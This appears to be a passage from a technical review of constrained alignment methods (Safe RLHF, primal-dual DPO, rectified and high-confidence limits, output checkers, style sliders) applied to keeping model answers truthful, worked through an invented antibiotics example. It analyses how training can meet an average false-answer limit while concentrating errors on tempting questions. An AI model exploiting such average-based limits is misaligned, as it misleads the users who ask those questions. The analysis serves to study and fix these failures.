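Only one of the 14 harm categories is about misinformation, and it is limited to ethics, laws and safety, so a wrong date for a battle would count as safe. The reply that promises antibiotics will cure a cold might count as harmful, but only if a worker knew it was false. Workers can often recognize harm from the text of an answer, but they usually need a fact-check to recognize a falsehood, so a truth constraint needs a checker in place of the crowdworkers' labels.

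Truth scores can be easier to interpret than harm costs. If every answer scores 0 or 1, the average is a false-answer rate. An average cost of −3 doesn't correspond to any particular share of harmful answers, because the cost scale has no natural unit.

A model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to most everyday questions, so a harm constraint mainly affects dangerous ones. But almost any factual question has a plausible wrong answer, so a truth constraint would affect the reward on ordinary questions too. Developers should therefore expect it to change the model's general behaviour more than the harm experiments suggest.

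A model can always satisfy a constraint on harm by refusing. It can always satisfy a constraint on truthfulness by answering "I don't know", provided that abstentions count as truthful. If the checker gives full marks only to correct answers, the model may lack the knowledge to reach the required level.

### When the requirement is too strict

When no policy can meet the requirement, for example because the model can answer too few of the questions correctly and abstaining earns no credit, the violation stays positive in every round, so λ keeps rising and style counts for less and less. Eventually training optimizes almost only for truthfulness, much as it would under strict priority, and the model still doesn't meet the requirement.

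Slater's condition, the standard assumption that rules this out, requires at least one policy to fall strictly below the limit. When it holds, the order in which the trainer and the imaginary opponent choose makes no difference, and a finite λ gives the best constrained policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, argue that the assumption is reasonable for harm because a model could refuse harmful requests. In the antibiotics example, a model that always says "I don't know" gives no false answers, so the condition holds for a 5% limit.

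Slater's condition requires a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, so it fails when the limit is zero false answers. The same abstaining model meets that limit, but no policy can do better than zero. At a style weight of 1, meeting a limit of 1% takes a λ of 2.36, and meeting a limit of 0.1% takes 3.51. Each further tenfold reduction in the limit adds about 1.15 to λ, and no finite λ brings false answers to zero.

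A developer can avoid guessing what accuracy is achievable by requiring the trained model to stay within a small tolerance of the reference model's accuracy, as *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* does. The reference model itself meets this requirement, so at least one acceptable policy always exists. However, if the reference model is wrong 30% of the time, the constraint also accepts a model that is wrong slightly more often.

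Many implementations put a ceiling on λ, which keeps training stable when the limit can't be met. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *LACONIC* both do this. But if meeting the limit requires a λ above the ceiling, the method turns into a weighted sum with the ceiling as its truth weight. In the antibiotics example, with a style weight of 3 and a ceiling of 2, the false-answer rate would settle at 13.2%. If λ stays at its ceiling, the model is probably violating the limit.

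### Why the last step may violate the limit

Even when the requirement is achievable, λ and the policy may never settle. In the same example with a style weight of 3, suppose the step size η is raised from 5 to 25. After some large early swings, λ alternates between 2.26 and 3.08, and the false-answer rate between 8.3% and 1.7%. The rate averages exactly 5% over rounds, so the algorithm meets the limit on average. But a company releases one model, usually the last, and if training stops on a round with the higher rate, that model gives false answers 8.3% of the time.

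A smaller step size would fix this case, but a second cause of oscillation is harder to remove. In real training, the policy takes only a small step towards the best policy for the current λ, and λ is updated while the policy is still changing. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem in which two players each control one number, and one tries to raise the product while the other tries to lower it. The solution is for both numbers to be zero, but if the players take equal, simultaneous steps, they slowly spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over 100 steps.

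That problem has no KL penalty, which can damp the circling. Li and colleagues show that standard updates can fail to settle even with one. Their second example has only two answers. The more rewarding one may have a probability of at most 30%, and the reference model already gives it exactly 30%, so the best policy is the reference model itself. Standard updates still swung back and forth around it.

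The standard guarantees for these methods cover the average over all rounds. A company could satisfy such a guarantee by keeping every version of the model and choosing one at random for each question, but this would be very impractical. More realistically, it could measure the false-answer rate of several late versions and release one that meets the limit. This requires no theory and works if the measurement is good.

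### Finding λ before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the back-and-forth by working out λ first. Once the best policy for each λ is known from the formula, the largest possible value of L becomes a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β · average over prompts of log( average over reference answers of exp( [b · style + λ · (truth − m)] / β ) )

The right multiplier minimizes D. Because D is convex, a search for its minimum can't get stuck in a false one. In the antibiotics example with a style weight of 3, D is 1.675 at λ = 1, 1.401 at λ = 2.53 and 1.450 at λ = 4. Calculating D requires only scored answers from the reference model. The developer then trains once on an ordinary weighted sum, which is why Huang and colleagues call the method one-shot.

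They tested it on Alpaca-7B with eight safety requirements, using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The predicted safety gains were close to those of the trained models. The estimate of λ was fairly stable with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict requirements. This is probably because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few high-scoring answers, which a small sample often misses.

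The method assumes that training will reach the ideal policy, but a neural network may not reach it. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this affects how closely models meet a safety requirement. With the same starting model and scoring models, and required safety gains from 3 to 9, one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller requirements and exceed the larger ones.

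Their alternative starts with the one-shot λ, trains for a while, measures the actual model's safety, and corrects λ before training again. With the same total number of passes through the data, this produced models whose safety was much closer to the required levels, and which were more helpful at a given level of safety. The paper's mathematical bounds don't predict this advantage, because the possible error of both methods grows with the square root of the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. The evidence for repeated correction therefore comes from the experiments, which used fairly small models.

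Zhang and colleagues also tried two requirements at once, with helpfulness as the objective and minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour. The models roughly met both requirements in all 14 combinations tested. The gain in helpfulness was 1.11 when both requirements were 0.2, and it vanished when both were 1.0.

### Steadier updates and fixed penalties

Li and colleagues keep the ordinary loop, but their implementation updates λ using twice the current violation minus the previous one, rather than the current violation alone. If the false-answer rate was 4 points over the limit in the last step and is 2 points over now, the ordinary method still raises λ, while theirs leaves it unchanged because the violation is already shrinking and 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. The method is called "optimistic" because it uses a prediction about the next step.

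They prove that, with suitable step sizes, a full version of the method converges to the best policy at the last step if the policy can be any distribution. For a neural network, they prove only that it ends up near the best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors. In their experiment on Alpaca-7B, the optimistic method met the safety requirement and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than the ordinary method. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the result is good evidence that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings, but weaker evidence of how it compares with a carefully tuned ordinary method.

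Pandit and colleagues stop λ from moving at all. They maximize

average reward − λ · max(violation, 0)

with a fixed λ. The maximum makes this different from a weighted sum, since the penalty disappears as soon as the policy meets the limit. They give a theorem that the violation is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. For a reward between 0 and 3 and a permitted overshoot of one percentage point, λ would have to be 300.

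The antibiotics example needs a far smaller penalty. At a style weight of 3, any fixed penalty above 2.53 gives exactly the 5% policy, because the penalty for a false answer over the limit is larger than the reward for its style. Any penalty below 2.53 gives the same result as a weighted sum. A fixed penalty of 10 would hold the limit at every style weight up to about 21. This is attractive for a developer who wants truthfulness to stay the same while style weights change, since they only have to set the penalty high enough.

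But the guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may not find. The penalty also switches on and off at the limit, so noisy measurements of the violation can make the updates erratic. Pandit and colleagues call harmlessness "non-negotiable" in their method but acknowledge that their limit applies to the average. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of other methods in about 60% of comparisons. The researchers had also replaced the cost model with one that learns directly from safe and unsafe labels, so the preference can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

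There is some evidence that a method built to respect the limit throughout training does better than a moving multiplier. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares the two on three fine-tuning tasks. Their usefulness scores were within 0.02 of each other, but the multiplier left more harm on two of the tasks. The multiplier was faster, because the other method has to calculate the constraint's gradient separately at each step.

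### Primal-dual DPO and TruthfulQA

Du and colleagues adapt the multiplier to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Their work might look like a direct test of a truth constraint because it reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with common misconceptions.

Their method has two stages. The first trains a model on helpfulness comparisons alone. For a given λ, the ideal policy's log-probabilities differ from that model's by −λ · cost/β, apart from a constant for each prompt. This difference therefore acts as a cost model, which the second stage fits directly to the harm comparisons. The method trains two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs, which saves a lot of memory.

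In the full algorithm, λ changes after each round, and the violation shrinks towards zero as the rounds, the data and the number of human safety labels grow. The guarantee is for a policy picked at random from all the rounds, so it has the weakness described above. For most of the models in the experiments, Du and colleagues instead fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so those models were trained on weighted sums. One other version started from the model with λ = 2 and adjusted λ for 20 steps, which took less than an hour. As expected, the multiplier rose while the model exceeded the cost threshold and then fell.

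The adjustable version was very sensitive to its threshold. Moving the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average helpfulness score from −9.96 to −4.26, while harmlessness fell from −3.05 to −4.54. A change this small should barely affect the best policy, so the training was probably unstable or had not run long enough to converge.

Du and colleagues report that their models did better on TruthfulQA than all the others they tested. But they used TruthfulQA only as a source of test questions. They trained the models on Safe RLHF's comparisons of helpfulness and harm, and scored the answers with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, which measure the same two qualities. The experiment neither constrained nor measured truthfulness, and an answer that repeated a harmless misconception would not have scored lower on harmlessness for being false.

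## A limit on the average or on every answer

Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers, but that wasn't the first version of the problem. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every answer:

maximize average helpfulness

subject to cost(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the policy gives

They considered this too hard to train, because reinforcement learning works with averages over sampled answers and can't easily control every possible answer. So they replaced the second line with

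average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a margin that the developer chooses. A larger d demands a lower average cost, which should make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out.

A limit on the average rate of false answers would allow two different kinds of model. Suppose users ask 100 questions equally often, and the limit is 5%. One model answers each question falsely 5% of the time. Another is always right on 95 questions and always wrong on the other five. Both meet the limit. But someone who doubts an answer from the first model can ask again and will probably get a true one, while the second model gives the same false answer to everyone who asks one of those five questions.

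### Where the permitted errors go

Training with one multiplier for all prompts favours the second kind of model. To see why, suppose that five of the 100 questions are like the antibiotics question, with a false answer that scores 1 for style. The other 95 have the same true answers and abstention, but their false answer scores 0.4 for style. The style weight is 3, β is 0.5, and the 5% limit applies to the average over all 100 questions.

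1. The limit counts false answers without regard to where they occur, so each one costs the same λ.
2. A false answer earns 3 points for style on a tempting question and 1.2 on an ordinary one.
3. After the penalty, these rewards are 3 − λ and 1.2 − λ. The difference is 1.8 whatever λ is, so the odds of a false answer are always exp(1.8/0.5), or about 37, times as high on a tempting question.
4. Training raises λ until the average false-answer rate is 5%, which happens at 1.06.

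| Questions | False-answer rate with one multiplier | Multiplier that would give 5% on each question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tempting | 49.8% | 2.53 |
| 95 ordinary | 2.6% | 0.73 |

The five tempting questions produce half of all the false answers. Moving a permitted error from an ordinary question to a tempting one leaves average truthfulness unchanged but improves style, so the ideal policy shifts errors to the tempting questions until the KL penalty outweighs the gain. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), it gives false answers to the tempting questions 99.9% of the time and almost never to the others. Even at β = 0.5, the most probable single answer to each tempting question is false, so a product that always gave the most probable answer would be wrong on all five and right on the other 95.

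A false answer pleases users most when they hope it is true, as people often do when they ask about their health or money, so questions like these are a bad place to concentrate errors.

### Good scores that offset bad ones

When truth scores are 0 or 1, all true answers get the same score, but graded scores can rate some above others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two answers with harmfulness scores of −10 and 5. The second is harmful, but the average is −2.5, so the pair passes. They call this "safety compensation". If the truth score is the share of correct claims and the required average is 0.9, an answer with no errors can make up for one in which a fifth of the claims are false.

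Peng and colleagues also observed the problem in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit left it with many unsafe answers, while their own method reduced the number. That method, Rectified Policy Optimization, maximizes

average of [ helpfulness − λ · max(cost, 0) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

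A safe answer now counts as zero cost however safe it is, so it can't offset a harmful one. In practice, the algorithm trains safe answers on helpfulness alone and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones. It updates λ by adding a multiple of the average of max(cost, 0), which is never negative, so λ can't fall.

Peng and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the original limit on every answer if λ can grow without bound. Any policy that sometimes gives a harmful answer would then face an unlimited penalty. But their algorithm caps λ to keep training stable, and the proof doesn't cover a capped λ.

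They tested safety rather than truthfulness. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model used in training judged safe, and the share that GPT-4 judged safe on a different set of prompts.

| Starting model and method | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | 96.1% | 72.0% |
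| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rectified | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The rectified models also scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the starting models, while the Safe RLHF models scored lower. This is good evidence that preventing compensation helps. However, GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the rectified models' answers unsafe, so these models were far from safe in every answer.

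Pandit and colleagues also take the maximum of a violation and zero, but they average the costs across answers first, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

When the truth score is either 0 or 1, rectification can give each false answer a penalty of 1 and each true answer a penalty of 0. The total penalty is then λ times the false-answer rate, the same as in a weighted sum with a truth weight of λ. The difference is that λ keeps rising as long as the model gives any false answers, so the target is a false-answer rate of zero instead of 5%. With a style weight of 3 and a ceiling of 5 on λ, the ideal policy still gives the false answer about antibiotics roughly once in 2,700 attempts.

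### High-confidence limits

A model can also meet a limit on its average by luck, because the developer only measures a sample of its answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They divide the prompts into two sets and use the first for training, with a requirement that is deliberately too strict:

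average cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ threshold

K is larger when the developer wants more confidence or has less data. The second set is for a final test. The algorithm measures the trained model's costs on m held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

measured average + t · s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

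For truthfulness, the test might use 1,000 held-out questions, a 5% limit on false answers and 90% confidence. A model that gave 4.5% false answers would fail, because its upper bound would be 5.3%. One that gave 4% would pass, with an upper bound of 4.8%. A model whose actual rate was above 5% would have at most about a 10% chance of being released. This guarantee would no longer hold if a developer kept retraining and retesting on the same questions until a model passed.

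Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on harmlessness. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 90% confidence, every model passed the final test and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. That fits the guarantee, but the algorithm never had to reject a model. They also tried five cost thresholds on a larger model, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

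The guarantee still applies only to an average, so a model that is always wrong on the same five questions out of 100 could meet a slightly looser limit. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If more people start asking about antibiotics in winter, the false-answer rate can exceed the limit even though the model hasn't changed.

### Limits on the worst cases

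Some methods focus on the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *conditional value at risk* as the average over a chosen fraction of the worst results. If true answers score 1 and false answers score 0, a limit on this average is equivalent to a limit on the false-answer rate. For example, requiring 90% of the worst 10% of answers to be true is the same as allowing up to 1% of all answers to be false.

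Applying it to questions is more useful, because a limit on the false-answer rate for the worst five questions would separate the two models in the opening example. The model that spreads its errors evenly has a rate of 5% on those questions, while the model that concentrates them has a rate of 100%.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of a model's costs with the reference model's, and their method can give more weight to the highest-cost answers. They too tested safety. When all the weight was on the highest-cost answers, their cost model judged 97% of answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The worst costs were lower than under Safe RLHF, but the average cost was higher and the answers tended to be less helpful. The results depended on the choice of weights, and two of the seven versions produced slightly fewer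 safe answers than Safe RLHF.

### A multiplier for every example

A more direct remedy is to give each question its own limit and its own multiplier. In the table, λ would then be 2.53 for the tempting questions and 0.73 for the ordinary ones, and the false-answer rate would be 5% on every question.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, do this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers without a reward. They minimize an average loss while requiring

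violation on example i ≤ ε, for every training example i.

Each example has a multiplier λᵢ that rises while the model violates that example's limit. Because the usual theory of multipliers does not hold for neural networks, the method also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. An optional relaxation loosens an example's limit by an amount u, with a penalty proportional to u². This would be important for truthfulness, because a single wrong entry in the answer key could otherwise make that example's multiplier rise indefinitely.

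They tested three tasks with small models. The table gives the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples. Lower values are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | One multiplier for all | One per example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages by relevance | 120 | 2.4 |
| Deciding when to use a software tool | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger fixed penalty removed the worst violations. In the refusal task, the model with individual limits refused every held-out unsafe prompt, and its score on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit lowered that score by 9%.

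None of these tasks measured factual truth. The tool task is probably the closest, because the model had to recognize when it lacked information or a suitable tool. The refusal limits apply to probabilities, for instance by requiring a refusal to have at least a certain probability on each unsafe prompt, so a sampled answer can still be the wrong one. The limits also cover only the training examples. Hounie and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to new examples, but they didn't prove how closely it would carry over.

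Reinforcement learning makes individual limits harder to enforce because new situations keep arising. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a limit in every situation requires a separate multiplier for each, so a second neural network has to estimate the multipliers. Ordinary updates make that network oscillate severely, and the researchers propose a more stable method. They studied reinforcement learning in general, not language models. To enforce a limit on untruthfulness in every answer, the second network would have to predict which questions have tempting false answers, including questions not asked during training.

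### Why no finite reward is enough

Even a separate multiplier for every question doesn't eliminate false answers. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential of the answer's reward. That exponential is never zero, so a finite penalty can't rule out an answer that the reference model might give. Li and colleagues derive a policy of this form for constrained training at any fixed values of the multipliers.

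*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about emotional support conversations. Under an exponential policy of this kind, the probability of a safe response approaches 1 only as the penalty for unsafe ones grows without limit, so the paper presents its penalty as a motivation for the design rather than a strict guarantee.

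Even a low error rate makes a false answer likely when a model answers many questions. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being false and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 answers are all true is 37%. For 10,000 answers, it is about 1 in 22,000.

### Checking answers before users see them

A filter with a checker that never makes a mistake can eliminate false answers, which a finite reward can't. The checker examines each answer, and the system draws another whenever the answer is false. The remaining answers keep their relative probabilities. In the antibiotics example with a style weight of 3, users would see the warm true answer 75.3% of the time, the plain true one 22.7% and "I don't know" 2.1%. This distribution is the best policy under a limit of zero false answers. Even if the model gave the false answer half the time, the system would need only about two draws on average.

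The guarantee now depends on the checker and on the system having an acceptable fallback, usually abstaining, for questions on which the model almost never produces a true answer.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a checker to decide whether the system should answer a question at all. The requirement is a chance constraint, meaning a limit on a probability, and it applies to each question separately:

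P( answer is false | question x ) ≤ ε

The system samples answers to the question one at a time, and an automatic checker marks each as valid or not. After n samples, the system calculates the share that failed and a margin of error:

margin = √( log( 2 · log₂(2n)/δ ) / 2n )

If the failure rate plus the margin is at most ε, the system generates one more answer and shows it to the user. It abstains if the failure rate minus the margin is above ε or if it runs out of samples. The margin is wide enough to allow for stopping at any point, and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong decision about the question. The answer shown can still be false, with probability up to ε.

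This experiment did test factual questions, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but with a very loose limit of 40%. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, many of which had no knowable answer. It used an average of 9.3 samples for easy questions and 6.1 for hard ones. Both averages seem too low for the formula. If log means the natural logarithm and δ is the stated 0.05, a question needs at least 17 samples to pass, even if every answer is valid, and at least seven to fail. The experiment may have used a narrower margin, so it is weak evidence for the stated guarantee.

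The formula also requires many samples to certify a strict limit. A 5% limit would take more than 1,200 valid answers in a row to a single question. A test with a fixed number of samples would need only 59, but the system couldn't stop early. If a reliable checker is available, it seems simpler to check the answer the user is about to see.

Long answers call for a filter that works on individual claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, study one that splits an answer into claims, scores each against reference documents and deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer takes a set of calibration questions with answers whose claims people or a trusted model have already checked. For each question, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. With 99 calibration questions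 and a target of 95%, the filter uses the 95th lowest of these thresholds. The guarantee is then

P( every remaining claim is true ) ≥ 95%.

The scorer can make mistakes without breaking this guarantee, because the calibration accounts for them. A poor scorer just makes the filter delete more. The guarantee does require new questions and answers to resemble the calibration data closely enough that nobody could tell from the data which came first, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

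Chen and colleagues tested factual truth directly and found that the guarantee can fail when the calibration data differ from the answers being filtered. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most noticeably in maths. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but partly because the filter then deleted everything from many more answers, and an empty answer counts as true. Retraining a model with a new style weight could also change its claims enough to require a new calibration.

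Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over questions, so the filter can fail every time on the same five questions out of 100. A model trained with one multiplier can fail in the same way.

Abstention rules also need to specify which error rate they limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the probability that a system answers and is wrong, and the probability that it is wrong when it answers. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets five of them wrong meets a 5% limit on the first probability, even though half of its answers are wrong.

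## Keeping answers correct when users change the style

Many products let users choose an assistant's tone or the length of its answers. No company can retrain a large model every time a user changes a setting, so the developer needs a model whose style can change after training. Any guarantee of truthfulness then has to hold at every setting a user can pick, not just the one the developer tuned.

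### How a style setting works

The method that needs the least compute is to put the reward weights in the prompt. During training, each prompt includes a line such as "warmth 3", and the trainer varies the number and uses it as the weight on warmth when computing the reward. One model learns to answer at every setting. Since the setting is part of the prompt, the formula for the ideal policy applies to each setting separately.

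A second method merges models. Rewarded Soups, which Cohere's researchers compared with LMOPD, trains one model per quality from the same starting point, then averages their parameters using weights the user chooses. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) use a variant in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They train one model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, subtract the second model's parameters from the first's, and add a multiple of the difference to a base model. They do the same for harmlessness. The user sets both multiples, and changing them takes seconds.

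*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the models' predictions instead of their parameters. For each candidate for the next token, the method raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Suppose a truth model gives "No" a probability of 60% and "Yes" 10%, while a style model gives "No" 20% and "Yes" 70%. With equal weights, the products are 0.35 for "No" and 0.26 for "Yes", so the answer begins with "No". With three-quarters of the weight on style, they are 0.26 and 0.43, so the answer begins with "Yes".

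This uses more memory than merging because all the models have to run at once, but it seems to work better. With three objectives weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of merged parameters. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, where one model had trained for quality and the other for faithfulness to the post, it generally outperformed both merging and retraining on a weighted sum. Shi, Chen and colleagues also prove that with a KL penalty, merging may be unable to produce the best policy for a given weighting of the objectives.

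### When the setting moves

Suppose a developer of the antibiotics assistant writes the style weight into the prompt and lets users set it from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the false answer at β = 0.5. In the second column, the truth weight stays at 1.53, the value that gave 5% false answers at a style weight of 1.

| Style weight | Truth weight fixed at 1.53 | Gated reward | A multiplier for each setting | Multiplier for the worst setting |
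|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With the fixed truth weight, any user can now cause the rise from 5% to 27.9% by moving the slider from 1 to 3. A user who does this to get a friendlier tone probably doesn't know that it also makes the answers less accurate.

A constraint can fail in the same way if the developer applies it to the average over all users. Suppose nine users in ten choose a style weight of 1 and the tenth chooses 3. Training settles on a single multiplier of 1.75, which meets the 5% limit on average, but users who choose 1 get false answers 3.3% of the time and users who choose 3 get them 20.1% of the time. The single multiplier concentrates errors on the warmest setting, much as it concentrates them on tempting questions.

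So the developer needs either a multiplier for each setting or a limit on the worst setting. Separate multipliers keep the rate of false answers at 5% for every trained setting, but a continuous slider would also need multipliers for the settings in between. Interpolation can approximate these. The midpoint between the multipliers for style weights of 1 and 3 is 2.03, which gives 5.2% false answers at a style weight of 2.

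Using the worst setting's multiplier everywhere is simpler, and makes the model more truthful than required at the lower settings. In this example, it lowers the average style score only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 at a style weight of 1. It is harder to know which setting is worst. If the company later extends the slider to 4 without retraining the multiplier, the false-answer rate at that setting is 11.4%.

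The gate doesn't need any of this tuning if the trainer applied it at every setting. Two limits on its guarantee matter more once users control the weight.

If a slider runs from cold to warm and its cold end uses a negative style weight, the gated reward truth · (1 + b · style) can give a true answer a negative score for being warm. At b = −3, the warm true answer scores −0.8 while the false answer still scores 0, and the false-answer rate rises to 10.8%. The developer can avoid this by scoring coldness as a separate quality with a positive weight.

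The other concerns general ways of working. In the earlier example of long and brief reasoning, the gated reward is higher for brief reasoning, which is less accurate, once the length weight passes 0.2. A user who moves a brevity slider from 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore lose 10 points of accuracy.

Strict priority avoids both problems in principle. The slider works only if the KL penalty is part of the style objective. In that case, moving the slider from 1 to 3 raises the warm true answer's share from 50.7% to 75.3% without allowing any false answers.

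### Mixing in a model trained only for style

A company might train one model carefully for truth, train another for warmth alone, and let the user blend the two. This undoes the careful training. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, and the logarithm of an ideal policy's probability contains the reward divided by β. If the style model's share is w, the blend is therefore the ideal policy for

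(1 − w) · (first model's reward) + w · style score.

This is a weighted sum, whatever rule produced the first model. A false answer that scored zero under the gate now scores w times its style score. The table shows the false-answer rate in the antibiotics example for several first models. The style model alone gives the false answer 53.0% of the time.

| First model | Alone | Half style model | Three-quarters style model |
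|---|---|---|---|
| Truth as the only reward | 4.3% | 18.8% | 34.0% |
| Constraint of 5%, style weight 1 | 5.0% | 19.6% | 34.4% |
| Gated reward, style weight 1 | 2.0% | 13.3% | 29.3% |
| Strict priority, false answer at one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.3% |

Strict priority does best because its ideal policy gives the false answer a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. A neural network's probabilities never quite reach zero, though. In the last row, the chance of a false answer grows from one in a million to one in 30 when the style model has three-quarters of the weight.

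Blending two models preserves the truthfulness gate if both were trained with it. An equal blend of a gated model with a style weight of 0 and one with a style weight of 3 gives the ideal policy for a gated reward with a style weight of 1.5, and its false-answer rate is 1.3%. A developer who wants adjustable warmth should therefore train the warmth model on answers that are both warm and true.

These figures treat each answer as a single unit. Combining probabilities token by token only approximates them, and merged parameters can behave differently from both, so none of the guarantees carries over exactly to those methods. Experiments on harmlessness suggest that the concern also applies to merging. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Liang and colleagues' merged model scored higher than Safe RLHF for helpfulness (2.00 against 1.58) but lower for harmlessness (3.25 against 5.44). They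 present it as an advantage that users can put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness by changing the multiples. If users had the same freedom over truth, the developer would no longer guarantee any level of it.

### Choosing the multiplier when the model answers

Training a model under a separate multiplier for each setting could take a lot of compute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method called LARA that does not change the model's parameters. Like Safe RLHF, LARA limits average harm, not falsehood.

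1. The developer samples 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the unmodified model and scores each answer for helpfulness and for harm.
2. A search finds the multiplier λ that brings the predicted average harm down to the limit. The search is easy because predicted harm never rises as λ rises, so the developer can keep halving the range.
3. When a user asks a question, the system samples several answers and shows the one with the highest value of helpfulness − λ · harm.

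The second step minimizes the same kind of function as the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues. They then train with the resulting multiplier, while this method uses it directly to choose answers. For a product with a style slider, the developer could score the sampled answers once and repeat the search for every style weight to produce a table of multipliers without retraining.

Chittepu and colleagues varied the limit for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing the best of 20 answers each time. Lower costs mean less harm.

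| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | impossible to meet |

The method met every limit the model could meet, usually with a little to spare. The jump to 17.37 indicates that the limit is close to the strictest one the model can meet.

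LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but not as well as Safe RLHF. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, adjusting the multiplier barely changed the results. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge doesn't separate the two qualities well, because its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized scoring models. They may be right, but the multiplier may also have mostly changed the scores it was calibrated on and had less effect on actual harm.

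Picking the best of 20 answers also makes errors appear more abruptly as the style weight rises. In the antibiotics example, with a truth weight of 1.53, the warm true answer has the highest total up to a style weight of about 3.8. In that range, the system shows the false answer at most 0.3% of the time, when none of the 20 samples is the warm true one. Above 3.8, the false answer has the highest total and the system shows it 99.7% of the time. A user moving a style slider could pass that point without warning, because the false answer is still rare at the settings just below it.

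The link between the multiplier λ and the limit is also weaker for methods that steer each token instead of choosing between finished answers. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic in that setting.

### What warmth training did to real models

In the antibiotics example, the invented scores make the style model inaccurate. The warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when real models are trained without a truth term.

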